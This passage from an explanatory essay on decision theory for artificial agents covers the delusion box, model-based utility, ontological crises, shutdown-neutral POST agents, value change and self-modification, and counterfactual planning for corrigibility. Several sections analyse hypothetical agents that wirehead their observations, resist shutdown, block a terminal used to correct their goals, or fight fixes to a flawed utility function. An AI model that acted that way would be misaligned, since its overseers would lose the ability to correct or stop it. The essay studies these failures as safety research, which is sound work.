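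One reply is to let utility depend only on what the agent finally owns. Suppose an agent swaps A for B, B for C and C for A, and pays a dollar each time. If more money is better, no utility function of this kind makes the round trip the best choice, because the agent could have kept A and its three dollars. Levine mentions such losses as a reason to expect that competition favours agents that behave like utility maximisers. A utility function over histories can still make the round trip the best choice, since the agent may enjoy trading. The reply also needs the premise that more money is better, because an agent that gives every state utility 0 is maximising utility whatever it does.

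But people do care about how outcomes come about. The customer, for example, wants her parcel kept dry throughout, and if utility could depend only on final states, we would have to count her as confused. Anyone who restricts what utility can depend on has to argue that the restriction suits the agent in question, and this requires some of the judgement that the theorem seemed to make unnecessary.

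Another reply is to require that the utility function be much simpler than the behaviour it explains. The coffee robot's policy has an entry for each of 64 states, while its goal, "Sam should no longer want coffee", is one short sentence. An observer who guesses this goal can also predict what the robot will do if someone moves the coffee shop. A utility function that copies the policy is as long as the policy, and the observer can't use it to predict anything beyond the behaviour already seen.

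This is the better reply, though it has two weaknesses. The length of a description depends on the language used, and behaviour reflects beliefs as well as goals. Levine imagines a drone with a wrong map that sets a pizza down on a motorway. A drone with a correct map that wanted to leave pizzas in traffic would do the same. Levine notes that, without further assumptions, nobody can recover both an agent's model of the world and its goal from behaviour alone.

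Different utility functions can fit the same choices, which is a problem for an observer trying to infer a planner's function from its behaviour. If a program stores a utility function and searches for actions that score well on it, we can read the program to find out what it maximises, and the claim that it maximises that function could turn out false. A planner that already has its utility function can use it even though other functions would fit its choices, but it still matters whether the function rates the right things.

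### The delusion box

Many formal models of agents use utility functions over observations, because observations are all that the agent directly receives. To show what this can lead to, Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, place a *delusion box* between the agent and the rest of its environment. The box is a program that turns each observation from the environment into the one the agent receives, and the agent chooses the program as part of its action. At first the box passes every observation on unchanged.

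They compare four agents, which resemble AIXI but have different utility functions.

| Agent | What it gets utility for | Uses the box? |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement-learning | The reward signal, which is part of its observation | Yes, to set the signal to its maximum |
| Goal-seeking | Observations that show the goal achieved, the sooner the better | Yes, to produce those observations |
| Prediction-seeking | Predicting its next observation correctly | Yes, to make its observations easy to predict |
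| Knowledge-seeking | Ruling out as many hypotheses about its environment as possible | Not consistently |

Let P be the probability that the first agent gives to there being such a box, and r the reward it expects per step if there is one and it leaves it alone. The maximum reward is 1. Using the box is worth more than P × 1, counting nothing for the case where the box doesn't exist. Leaving it alone is worth less than P × r + (1 − P) × 1, even if the agent gets the maximum reward whenever there is no box. The first is larger once

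P > 1 / (2 − r)

so an agent that expects rewards of 0.5 will use the box by the time it is two-thirds sure of it. The goal-seeking agent may need much less persuading. Its utility halves with every step of delay. If three faked observations would show the goal achieved, and actually achieving it takes ten steps, a probability above 2³⁻¹⁰, or 1/128, is enough.

The knowledge-seeking agent is different because it can learn only from the real environment, not from a program it wrote itself. Ring and Orseau support these conclusions with short arguments, which they distinguish from rigorous proofs. Their argument about the knowledge-seeking agent covers a version that already knows its true environment.

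None of the first three agents makes a mistake by its own standard. Each assigns the same utility to any two histories with the same observations, whatever happened in the rest of the world. The designers wanted something else and used the observations as a proxy for it.

Ring and Orseau then allow the environment to rewrite the agent's code. In a simplified case, the only possible replacement is a program that always gives itself a reward of zero. The reward-maximising agent has the same best policy as an agent whose only goal is to preserve its own code, because only losing that code can still lower its reward.

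A system trained with rewards won't necessarily look for a delusion box. Ring and Orseau's agent has the reward signal as its utility function by definition, but Levine points out that a system trained to earn rewards often doesn't end up pursuing reward itself, especially in surroundings unlike those it was trained in.

### Rating inferred states

Bill Hibbard proposed in 2012 that an agent should get utility for the states it infers and treat its observations only as evidence about them. He called this a *model-based utility function*. The agent first uses its past actions and observations to learn a model of its environment. It then works out how probable each sequence of states is, and averages the utility of those sequences:

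U(h) = Σ P(z | h) · u(z)

Here *h* is a record of actions and observations, and the sum runs over the sequences of states *z* that the model allows.

Suppose the parcel robot has an accurate moisture sensor and has to cross the yard, where it rains with probability 0.2. The robot could tape over the sensor so that the sensor always reads "dry".

| Utility of 1 for | Sensor left alone | Sensor taped |
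|---|---|---|
| A "dry" reading on arrival | 0.8 | 1 |
| A dry parcel on arrival | 0.8 | 0.8 |

With the second utility function, the robot gains nothing by taping the sensor. Its model predicts that a taped sensor will read "dry" in any weather, so the reading no longer raises its estimate that the parcel is dry. If the robot also had a cover it could pull over the parcel when rain started, taping the sensor would leave the robot worse off.

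The method works only if the model represents the sensor as fallible. A robot whose model treats wetness and the sensor reading as the same thing will still use the tape. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* regards model-based utility as the natural way to avoid such shortcuts, but warns that inaccurate models lead to much simpler disasters. For example, someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot himself while trying to dry his hair.

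There is also the question of how to write the utility function. Someone has to find "the parcel is dry" among the model's states. That is easy in a model with five named features, but if the agent learns its own model, its designers can't know beforehand what the states will be. (An agent's acts might also change the utility function itself, which is a later topic.)

### When a better model leaves out what mattered

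de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, describes an agent that knows only classical physics and has the goal of keeping a region at a certain temperature. Its utility function refers to temperature, which depends on the movement of atoms. Then it adopts a quantum model, in which atoms aren't fundamental and may not appear at all. The new model predicts better, but the utility function no longer rates anything in it. De Blanc calls this an *ontological crisis*, an ontology here being the agent's model of what there is.

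Rating observations would avoid the crisis, because the agent has the same sensors whatever it believes about physics. De Blanc rejects this because people who build an agent care about its effects on the world, and a signal is only a proxy for those effects, as the delusion box illustrates. He proposes keeping the old utility function and translating the new model's states into the old ones. A function φ gives each new state a probability distribution over old states, and the new state's utility is the average utility of the old states, weighted by those probabilities.

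The difficulty is to find φ. De Blanc looks for two translations, φ from new to old and another from old to new, that allow each model to stand in for the other:

1. Start with a state of the new model and translate it into the old one.
2. Use the old model to predict the result of an action.
3. Translate the result back.
4. Compare it with what the new model predicts directly.

De Blanc makes the same comparison in the other direction and for every action, and makes similar comparisons for what the agent will see. He measures each mismatch by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are the same and grows as one becomes a worse approximation to the other. The best pair of translations is the one with the smallest total divergence. The comparisons don't use names, so the new model doesn't need a word for "atom".

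He tests the method on an agent in a corridor. The agent believes the corridor has four cells and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can move left or right, and can see whether it is at the left end, at the right end or in between. Then it learns that the corridor has five cells. The translation below is the best of ten runs of a program that starts with a random guess and repeatedly improves it. The last column adds a second utility function, for an agent that values the old cells at 0, 1, 2 and 3 from left to right.

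| New cell | Corresponds to old cell | Utility for the goal of standing at the right end | Utility if the old cells were worth 0, 1, 2, 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about equally | 0 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 3 |

The agent should still go to the right-hand end, as expected. De Blanc remarks that translating a state from one model to the other and back nearly recovers it. This holds when starting from the old model, where each cell has at least a 0.85 probability of returning to itself. But the new model's middle cell has no counterpart in the old model, so its probability of returning to itself is only 0.28.

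De Blanc presents the method as a first attempt. It covers only models with finitely many states and unchanged sensors and actions, and the computation becomes impractical for large models. A deeper limit is that the structure of the two models doesn't determine what the person who wrote the goal would have accepted. Suppose an agent wants a room full of green plants, and its new model distinguishes living plants from plastic ones. If both behaved alike as far as the old model could predict, the method translates both to "green plant" and gives them the same utility, even if the person would have rejected plastic.

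Later work gives conditions under which the hidden variables of two models must translate into one another. Levine describes these conditions, the *natural latents* of Wentworth and Lorell. They apply to models that make the same predictions, but an agent usually replaces its model because the new one predicts better.

De Blanc also considers starting with a single model in which only some states have a utility, and having the agent extend the utility function to the rest. Another proposal deliberately leaves some comparisons open.

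### Worlds that an agent doesn't rank

*Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) is about how to keep artificial agents from resisting shutdown. An agent whose utility function counts paperclips will usually do better in a longer history, so it has a reason to stop people from switching it off. An earlier theorem of Thornley's, restated in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026), assumes among other things that the agent doesn't mind interfering with its shutdown button. Under these assumptions, the agent will press the button itself if it prefers what it expects to happen with the button pressed, and will prevent the pressing if it prefers what it expects otherwise.

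Thornley therefore proposes to train agents to have preferences only between histories of the same length, where length is the number of time steps before shutdown. Thornley calls this condition "Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories" (POST). Such an agent prefers two paperclips in one step to one paperclip in one step, but has no preference between either of these and five paperclips in two steps.

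Thornley calls the agent's lack of preference between the long history and each of the short ones a *preferential gap*. Slightly improving either history doesn't make the agent prefer it. This differs from indifference, because an agent that was indifferent between the long history and each short one would, by transitivity, be indifferent between the short ones too, and this agent isn't. Its preferences are incomplete, so von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem doesn't apply, and no single utility function over all histories represents them.

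Such an agent can adopt the rule of never choosing an option it considers worse than one it has already turned down. This answers the familiar objection that it can lose through a series of trades. Without the rule, it might swap two paperclips in one step for the long history, and then swap that for one paperclip in one step. It doesn't rank the options in either swap, yet it ends with something worse than it started with. The rule prevents the second swap because the agent has already turned down two paperclips in one step.

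Thornley still has to show that the agent won't choose at random between resisting shutdown and allowing it. Thornley first argues that a competent agent never assigns probability zero to a possible length. If it did, no evidence could change its mind, and it would bet everything it had against that length for no gain. So its choices are between lotteries over the same lengths, which differ only in how probable each length is and what happens in it. Thornley extends POST to lotteries, so that the agent also has no preference between lotteries that share no lengths.

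The next premise is that an agent won't give something up for a change it doesn't care about. In Thornley's illustration, an ice-cream shop chooses a customer's free flavour by spinning a wheel. The customer has no preference among the flavours, so she should refuse when the assistant offers to bias the wheel for a dollar. In general, if an agent has no preference between the possible results of lottery X, and lottery Y differs from X only in shifting their probabilities and making at least one of them worse and none better, then the agent prefers X. Applied to lengths, this means that the agent never accepts worse results just to make one length more probable than another, which Thornley calls *Neutrality*.

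Suppose a paperclip-making agent realises that people want to shut it down. Resisting would cost it one paperclip.

| | Shut down after one step | Shut down after two steps | Expected paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 1 paperclip (probability 0.9) | 3 paperclips (0.1) | 1.2 |
| Resist shutdown | 0 paperclips (0.1) | 2 paperclips (0.9) | 1.8 |

An agent that maximises expected paperclips resists shutdown. A neutral agent compares the rows one length at a time, finds that allowing shutdown gives one more paperclip in each column, and allows it. If resisting didn't reduce the number of paperclips, the argument wouldn't show that the neutral agent allows shutdown.

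In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) train agents towards such preferences with a reward that penalises them for repeatedly choosing histories of the same length. Thorstad objects that this makes agents ignore how their choices affect the length of a history, which matters because longer histories often let them do more good. He compares them with a man who reasons that he will be richer if he doesn't pay his taxes, whether or not he goes to jail, and overlooks that paying makes jail less likely. In one of Thorstad's examples, an agent in a small grid can press a button to extend the game from two steps to five. If the short game offered one coin and the long game 100, an ordinary agent would collect 100, while one that chose between the lengths with equal probability would average 50.5. Cullen and colleagues would count both as fully useful, since they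 compare each result with the best possible in a game of the same length.

Thornley had answered part of this objection in advance. Reasoning one case at a time misleads the tax-dodger because he would rather pay his taxes and stay out of jail than not pay and go to jail. The POST agent has no preference between a short history and a long one, so reasoning this way doesn't make it overlook anything that matters by its own preferences.

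That defends the agent's consistency, but its owners may well have the preference it lacks. Suppose that an accident at the stairs ends the history of the earlier robot without pads. The long way is worth 0 with an accident and 80 without one, while the short way is worth 3 with an accident and 100 without one. The short way is better in each case, so a neutral robot takes it, however likely an accident is there. If the probability of an accident on the short way were 0.5, its expected utility would be 51.5, against 79.2 for the long way. A designer could avoid this loss by counting only a deliberate shutdown as the end of a history. A wreck would then be a bad state in a continuing history, and the robot would take the long way.

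## The planner's own later choices and values

A long plan includes choices that the planner will make only later, when it may have lost interest in the plan or acquired different values. The planner therefore has to predict its own choices as well as the weather and the behavior of other agents. It also has to decide which values to use when scoring the result. *Present-value evaluation* scores a future by the planner's current utility function, and *later-value evaluation* scores it by the utility function the planner would have in that future.

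A planner that predicts its later choice must still decide which values to score it by. A gardener may know that if she moves to the city, she will stop caring about her garden and let it die. The garden's death would be a loss by her present values but would hardly matter by the values she would have in the city.

### Professor Procrastinate

In 1978, Holly Smith, then Holly Goldman, published the best-known example of a predictable later choice. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019) describes it, a graduate student asks Professor Procrastinate to review a paper before a job talk. If Procrastinate agrees and writes the review, the student gets a first-rate job. If she declines, someone else gives mediocre comments and the student gets a second-rate job. If she agrees but doesn't write it, the student gets no job. Procrastinate can write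 the review, but if she agrees, she will freely choose not to. Philosophers usually only rank the three results, but we can give them values of 10, 5 and 0.

According to *possibilism*, she ought to agree, because agreeing is part of the best course of action open to her over the rest of her life. According to *actualism*, she ought to decline, because declining would actually lead to an outcome worth 5, and agreeing to one worth 0. Possibilists and actualists can agree about what she is able to do but disagree about whether "agree and write" is a relevant option for her when she answers the student.

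Most of this literature assumes there is a fact about what she would do. *Probabilism* offers a third answer, meant for people who think freedom requires an open future. A planner that maximises expected utility needs only the probability *p* that she would write the review. Agreeing is worth 10*p*, so she should agree if *p* is above 0.5.

Critics of possibilism object that acting on it can produce the worst result. In a harsher version of the story, the student commits suicide after getting no offers, and possibilism still implies that Procrastinate ought to agree. Possibilists reply that she has an unconditional obligation to agree and write the review, and may also have a conditional obligation to decline, given that she won't write it. Critics add that a friend who knew her habits would advise her to decline. Possibilists can accept this, because the best advice isn't always true. Fred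 Feldman imagines a child who always does the opposite of what people tell him. If hundreds of lives depend on his turning right, we shouldn't tell him to turn right, even though he ought to.

The main objection to actualism is that it lets people escape obligations by having a bad character. Suppose a murderer will kill ten people tomorrow if he kills no one today, but will kill no one tomorrow if he kills one person today. Actualism implies that he ought to kill one person today, even though he could easily kill no one on either day.

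Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter accept that conclusion for the options he has today, but for options that cover both days, they say he ought to kill no one. He can't satisfy both obligations. Possibilism can also be too lenient. In one example, Apathetic Andy will give money to charity tomorrow only if he reads Peter Singer tonight. If he plays video games instead, he will spend the money on more games. He *could* play tonight and still give tomorrow, so possibilism permits him to play.

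Securitists take a middle position, counting an option only if the agent can secure it now. On their view, Procrastinate should agree to write the review if she could make sure of writing it by forming a firm intention today, and decline if she would put it off whatever she intended today.

This seems right for a planner choosing its next action. The parcel robot would push the door too often if it treated whether the door is locked as something it could choose. Procrastinate makes the same mistake if she treats her later writing as part of today's choice when nothing she does today will bring it about. Possibilism is more plausible as a standard for blame, since the murderer can hardly excuse today's killing by pointing to what he would otherwise do tomorrow.

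### Naive, sophisticated and resolute planning

The same problem arises when only the agent's own interests are at stake. Christopher Woodard describes Smith, who would benefit from a trip but is so afraid of flying that if she buys a plane ticket, she won't board the plane. Woodard finds it hard to believe that this is irrelevant to whether she should buy the ticket, although the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that intuitions about such cases are mixed.

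Economists and decision theorists distinguish three ways of planning for choices like these:

- A *naive* planner picks the plan that looks best now and assumes that it will carry it out.
- A *sophisticated* planner predicts what it would choose at each later point, rules out plans it wouldn't follow, and picks the best of the rest.
- A *resolute* planner picks the best plan and later follows it because it has adopted it, even if another action then looks better.

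Robert Strotz analysed the first two kinds of planner in the 1950s, and Edward McClennen defended resolute choice in a 1990 book. Procrastinate's case shows the differences if we add illustrative numbers for the values she will have when the paper arrives.

| Result | Value when the student asks | Value when the paper arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Agree and write | 10 | 4 |
| Decline | 5 | 3 |
| Agree and don't write | 0 | 6 |

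A naive Procrastinate agrees to write the review, expecting 10, but then doesn't write it and ends up with 0 by the values she had when she agreed. A sophisticated one works backwards from the last choice. She sees that when the time came to write, she would prefer not writing, worth 6 to her then, to writing, worth 4, so she declines and gets 5. A resolute one agrees, writes the review and gets 10.

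A sophisticated planner can also act in advance to change its later choice, as Ulysses did when he had his sailors tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. Procrastinate could leave a large deposit with a colleague that she would lose if she didn't write the review. If arranging this lowers the value of the outcome by 1, agreeing is worth 9 by her present values, which is better than declining but worse than being resolute.

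McClennen argues for resolute choice on the grounds that it can leave every stage of the agent better off. In the table, writing the review is better than declining by both sets of values, 10 against 5 and 4 against 3. A sophisticated planner that can't bind itself still declines. But once the paper arrives, Procrastinate can no longer decline. She has to choose between an option worth 4 and one worth 6, and it is unclear why her earlier plan should be a reason to choose the 4.

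Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle (1983) illustrates this objection. A billionaire offers someone a million dollars for intending, at midnight, to drink a toxin the next afternoon that will make her ill for a day. She will be paid before the time comes to drink, and she is free to change her mind. By the afternoon she seems to have no reason to drink, but if she can foresee this, she may be unable to form the intention and so get nothing. Defenders of resolute choice say she should drink, because adopting and following the plan leaves her much richer than never adopting it.

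Whether or not resoluteness is rational, a planner can't become resolute by assuming that she is. If Procrastinate calls herself resolute and then doesn't write, her planning was naive. If she knows that she keeps her resolutions, then as a sophisticated planner she will predict that she would write, and she will agree to do it. Resolute and sophisticated planning both require an accurate prediction of what she would do.

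### The Simpleton's Gambit

Procrastinate's values shift only slightly, but an artificial agent might be able to replace its values completely. Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring described an extreme case, the *Simpleton's Gambit*, in 2011. An agent is promised the highest possible utility from then on if it lets itself become a simpleton, a program that always takes the same default action. LessWrong's *Simpleton Gambit* concludes that a utility maximiser would accept, since nothing else could be worth more. It also warns that an agent mistaken about the offer would do very badly, because it could no longer take any other action.

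This conclusion is correct if the offer delivers what the agent values now. If the coffee robot cares only that Sam gets his coffee, and becoming a simpleton would guarantee Sam coffee for life, the robot loses nothing by accepting. The conclusion does not follow if the offer only makes the simpleton rate everything highly.

Heinisch, in *Universal agents and utility functions*, considers agents whose utility function is stored in memory, where an accident, a programmer or the agent itself might overwrite it. Three of them differ in how they treat such changes:

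- Agent 1 uses its present utility function and acts as if it would always keep it.
- Agent 2 anticipates the changes and scores each step by the function it will have at that step.
- Agent 3 scores the whole history in hindsight, by the function it will have at the end.

In the version of the gambit where the simpleton's function assigns the maximum value to everything, Agent 3 always accepts. Agent 2 accepts if the later gain is greater than the immediate loss, measured by its present function. Suppose there are ten later steps, and it expects 0.8 at each if it refuses and 1 at each if it accepts. The later gain is 2, so it accepts if the immediate loss is less than 2. Agent 1 has trouble predicting how the change would affect its later choices, so the two futures look almost the same to it. Its decision therefore depends on whether its present function happens to assign value to what is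 in its memory.

Heinisch rejects Agent 1 because it prepares for opportunities that it predictably won't take. That leaves Agent 2, and Heinisch invited readers to point out its flaws. One reader replied that Agent 2 would try to acquire utility functions that are easy to satisfy. Another proposed a fourth agent, which predicts that its later choices will follow its later utility functions but scores the results by its present one. This agent treats its later selves as players in a game, each with its own payoffs.

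A game from the same discussion shows what such a forecast changes. An agent chooses between A and B twice. Between the two choices, a program changes the agent's values, whichever option the agent chose first.

| Choices | Value at the first choice | Value at the second choice |
|---|---|---|
| A, then A | 10 | −1 |
| A, then B | −1 | 10 |
| B, then A | 0 | 0 |
| B, then B | 1 | 1 |

An agent that doesn't foresee the change in its values chooses A and expects 10. Its later self then chooses B, and the result is worth −1 by the original values. An agent that foresees the change and judges outcomes by its present values chooses B first, because its later self will choose B again, and that result is worth 1. An agent that judges outcomes by its later values chooses A knowing it will choose B later, since A followed by B is worth 10 by those values. If we only saw the agent choose A, we couldn't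 tell whether it had predicted badly or had used its later values.

### Three value functions

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, give precise versions of these approaches. In their model, each action has two parts, a move in the world and a choice of the policy or utility function the agent will have next. They define three value functions. Let u_now be the present utility function, u_next the one that the action installs, and h′ the history after the next observation. V(h′, π) is the value of continuing with policy π, and γ is the discount factor. The value of an action is then the expected value of

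- *ignorant*: u_now(h′) + γ · V(h′, present policy)
- *hedonistic*: u_next(h′) + γ · V(h′, present policy)
- *realistic*: u_now(h′) + γ · V(h′, next policy)

The ignorant and realistic versions of V use u_now for every later step, while the hedonistic version uses whatever utility function the agent has at each step.

Suppose someone offers an agent a small payment to accept a change that will make it content with anything. The agent now values working at 0.8 and idling at 0.1, but after the change it will value everything at 1. The payment adds 0.05, and the changed agent will idle.

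| Planner | Whose policy it expects to follow later | Whose values score the result | Refuse | Accept | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorant | Its present one | Present | 0.8 | 0.8 + 0.05 = 0.85 | Accept |
| Hedonistic | Its present one | Later | 0.8 | 1 + 0.05 = 1.05 | Accept |
| Realistic | Its later one | Present | 0.8 | 0.1 + 0.05 = 0.15 | Refuse |

The ignorant planner wrongly expects to go on working after the change, so it treats the payment as pure gain, and by its own values it ends up with 0.15 instead of 0.85. The hedonistic planner's error, if it is one, is in how it scores the result. It would accept the payment even if it knew it would idle. Everitt and colleagues note that their result about hedonistic agents also holds for a version that predicts its later choices correctly.

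The realistic planner cares about its later values only because they affect what it will do. A later self that is content with anything might keep working out of habit. If it would work with probability *q*, accepting is worth 0.1 + 0.7*q* + 0.05. This is more than 0.8 when *q* is above about 0.93, so the realistic planner would then accept too.

Everitt and colleagues illustrate the hedonistic case with an agent that plays chess through a text interface. The designers want it to play well, but a bug lets it submit a command that replaces its utility function with one that always returns 1. A hedonistic agent submits the command. A realistic agent doesn't, because if it did, its later self would have no reason to win. At worst, the changed hedonistic agent cares only about surviving to enjoy its new utility.

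A survival goal can also make an agent overcautious. Ring and Orseau imagine an agent whose only goal is to preserve its original code, in an environment that deletes the code for one step whenever the agent takes a certain action. Once the agent is sure enough of this, it never tries the action again, so it would never find out if the action became safe.

### What the theorem assumes

Everitt and colleagues prove three results:

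- For a hedonistic agent, it is always optimal to install a utility function that gives the maximum to everything.
- An ignorant agent is indifferent between modifying itself and not, so it may damage itself by accident.
- If a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, every policy it later adopts chooses actions that are just as good by its first utility function.

The proof for the realistic agent goes one step at a time. Suppose the current policy is optimal and the agent considers a new one that would act badly after some observation. Keeping the current policy would be better after that observation and at least as good after every other. The agent assigns every observation a positive probability, so the new policy has a lower expected value and the agent doesn't adopt it. The same argument applies at the next step.

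Hibbard had argued for a similar conclusion in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011). His agent modifies itself only if doing so is strictly better, and he showed that it would leave itself unchanged. The later theorem does not depend on this tie-breaking rule. It allows harmless changes, such as replacing a slow program with a faster one that makes the same choices, and shows that no optimal policy leads to harmful ones.

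The theorem also assumes that neither the utility functions nor the agent's predictions of its observations depend on the modifications themselves. The offer above violates this assumption because the agent gets the 0.05 for agreeing to the change. A realistic planner would agree to the change if the reward were worth more than 0.7, which is what it loses by idling. Without a reward, the ignorant planner would be indifferent to the change.

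The theorem guarantees good choices only in histories that the agent's policies can lead to, so a later policy may be terrible in situations that never arise. It also doesn't rule out an agent tampering with its observations, as in the delusion box example.

Perfect optimisation turns out to be essential. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, study agents that may choose an action whose value is up to ε below the best. For a self-modifying agent, the possible loss measured at step *t* is

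min(ε / γᵗ⁻¹, 1 / (1 − γ))

where each step's utility is between 0 and 1. The first term grows because discounting makes later losses look small. If a change will cost ε/γᵗ⁻¹ at step *t*, the discounted cost today is only ε, which the agent may accept.

With ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, the possible loss is about 0.1 at step 23, and by step 67 it has reached 10, the most the agent could ever get. Heavier discounting speeds this up. Tětek and colleagues find no such growth for perfect optimisers with slightly wrong beliefs, utilities or discount factors. With the same γ, such an agent loses at most 0.2 from an error of 0.01 in its utility function, however long it runs. These are worst cases, and many imperfect optimisers may do much better. But any real agent makes imperfect choices, so the original theorem doesn't guarantee that its values will last.

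Even a perfect realistic planner can cause trouble. If its designers have made a mistake in its utility function, the planner will resist their attempts to correct the mistake. If they intended its utility function to change as it learned, it will prefer to stop learning. If they built in random exploration, the planner may remove it, because exploring usually lowers expected utility.

### Planning in an altered world

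Holtman (2021), in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, proposes to avoid such resistance by changing the world model that the agent plans with. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a hypothetical system that can match or exceed people at general problem solving.) The agent learns a model of the real world and uses it to construct a second, deliberately different model. It finds the action that would maximise expected utility in the second world, then performs that action in the real one.

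Holtman introduces altered models with a game in which a player throws a green die and a red die and adds the numbers. The diagram of the altered game is a copy of the original, except that every face of the red die has a 6. The altered diagram would be false as a theory of the real game, but Holtman uses the altered model as a specification of how the agent should choose, so the agent doesn't have to believe that its planning world is real.

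One of the designs has an input terminal through which people can improve the agent's reward function. In a simplified version, suppose the agent scores 0.8 by its present values if it keeps its goal and 0.1 if people replace that goal. People will replace the goal with probability 0.5 unless the agent blocks the terminal, which lowers its score by 0.02. In the altered model, the goal never changes.

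| Planner | Leave the terminal alone | Block it |
|---|---|---|
| Realistic | 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.45 | 0.78 |
| With the altered model | 0.8 | 0.78 |

The realistic planner blocks the terminal. The other planner leaves it alone, because blocking it would gain nothing in its planning world. When an update arrives in the real world, the agent starts planning with the new goal.

This repeats the ignorant planner's mistake on purpose and brings back some of its problems. The agent may start a long project today although people will probably change its goal tomorrow. It also has no reason to protect the terminal. If repairing a loose cable would reduce the value in the planning world from 0.8 to 0.79, the agent would leave the cable loose. And if the altered model left out every change to the agent's goals, the agent would accept the payment of 0.05 to become content with anything.

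The designer therefore has to choose which changes the altered model leaves out. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) leaves out only updates that arrive through designated channels. It calls a goal *corrigible* if the best actions would always be the same even if the goal were guaranteed to survive these updates. The model still includes other changes, so an agent with a corrigible goal can accept its designers' corrections and still refuse a stranger's offer.

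### Whether present values deserve this authority

Everitt and colleagues measure an agent's performance by its first utility function, which they assume captures what its designers want. No similar assumption justifies judging a person's choices by her present values, which are just the ones she holds after losing some and before acquiring others.

Derek Parfit's example of a young Russian nobleman, from *Reasons and Persons* (1984), shows why someone might want their present values to prevail over their later ones. The nobleman will inherit vast estates in several years. He is a socialist and intends to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. So he signs a document that will give the land away automatically and can be revoked only with his wife's consent. He makes her promise to refuse, even if he later asks her to consent. He tells her that if he loses his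 ideals, she should think of the man asking for her consent as someone else.

By his present values, the nobleman does the right thing, and many readers sympathise with him. But the reasoning doesn't depend on how good his ideals are. A young man who planned to evict his tenants, and feared that he would grow kinder, would have the same reason to sign a document enforcing the evictions. It also matters how his values would change. Wealth might make the nobleman selfish, or he might learn that the peasants would be better off under another arrangement. If he now values the peasants' welfare, and the gift of land is only his present idea of how to improve it, he can allow for learning and still judge outcomes by his present values.

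A planner can't always judge its options by the values it will hold later, because those values may depend on what it chooses. *Prudence for Changing Selves* (Krister Bykvist, 2006) discusses someone deciding whether to marry. If she marries, she will come to prefer being unmarried, and if she stays unmarried, she will come to prefer being married. She can't choose the option that her later self would prefer, because whichever she chooses, her later self will prefer the other.

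She might still ask which choice would turn out less badly. Suppose her later ratings are as follows.

| Her choice | Later rating of married life | Later rating of unmarried life |
|---|---|---|
| Marry | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Stay unmarried | 0.5 | 0.3 |

If she wants the life she will rate most highly while living it, she should marry, since 0.4 is more than 0.3. If she wants the least regret, she should stay unmarried, because the other life would then look better by only 0.2, compared with 0.5 if she married. Later-value evaluation doesn't decide between these rules, and both compare numbers from different utility functions.

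L. A. Paul argues in *Transformative Experience* (2014) that people sometimes can't predict how they will later rate an outcome. Her examples include becoming a vampire and having a first child. Such an experience can be *epistemically* transformative, meaning that nobody can know what it is like without having it, and *personally* transformative, meaning that it changes what the person cares about. Someone who has never had a child therefore can't value parenthood in the usual way, by imagining it. Paul suggests that such a person could instead choose based on whether they want to discover what that life is like and who they would become.

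One reply is to treat this as ordinary uncertainty. If 70% of people like her later rate parenthood at 0.9 and the rest rate it at 0.2, its expected rating is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.69. Paul objects that someone who decides this way lets other people's reports replace her own point of view. The reports also come from people whose values have already changed, and the simpleton would report perfect contentment too. They are good evidence of how she would feel, but they don't settle whether her later feelings should decide the matter now.

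Richard Pettigrew, in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), proposes a compromise between present and later values. He treats a person's past, present and future selves somewhat like the members of a group, and scores each possible life by a weighted average of their utilities:

U(life) = Σ weight of each self × that self's utility for the life

Past selves can have some weight, for instance because the present self benefits from sacrifices they made. Present-value evaluation is the special case where the present self has all the weight. A person may also give more weight to selves that resemble her present one, so people who use the formula can disagree about how much a very different later self should count.

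We can apply this to the offer to become content with anything. Suppose the present self has weight *w* and the later self has weight 1 − *w*. Refusing is worth 0.8 whatever *w* is, because the agent's values then stay the same. Accepting is worth 0.15*w* + 1.05(1 − *w*), which is more than 0.8 only if *w* is below about 0.28, so the agent would accept only if it gave its later self more than about 0.72 of the weight.

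But this calculation relies on the later self's rating of 1. That self has no preference between any two outcomes, so a function that gives 0 to everything would represent its preferences equally well. With that function, accepting is worth 0.15*w* + 0.05(1 − *w*), which is below 0.8 for every weight. A weighted average needs a common scale for the utilities of different selves, such as how satisfied each would be, and their preferences alone don't provide one.

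## Which possibilities a limited planner considers

The planners in the earlier examples were given a short list of states and actions. Most planners have to draw up their own list, and they can't include everything. In *Against Optimality*, Pollock points out that an agent that takes account of only 300 yes-or-no features can distinguish 2³⁰⁰ situations, or about 10⁹⁰. A planner therefore has to ignore most differences between possible worlds, and which ones it ignores can change what it does.

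### Small worlds

In 1954 Leonard Savage, a founder of modern decision theory, distinguished between *small worlds*, which contain only a few of the distinctions an agent could draw, and the *grand world*, which contains all of them. According to *Making decisions in large worlds*, he illustrated this with two proverbs. An agent is in a small world if it can always look before it leaps, and in a large one if there are bridges it can't cross until it comes to them. *Are rational actor models rational outside small worlds* contrasts a manufacturer who can safely claim that no other design for a can uses less tin with one who designs a flight control system and can't foresee every condition in which it will operate.

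A coarse model gives the same choice as a fine one if it rates each coarse outcome correctly. Let C be a coarse outcome that covers several worlds *w*, and let *a* be an act. The right utility for C is the average

u(C, a) = Σ P(w | C, a) · u(w)

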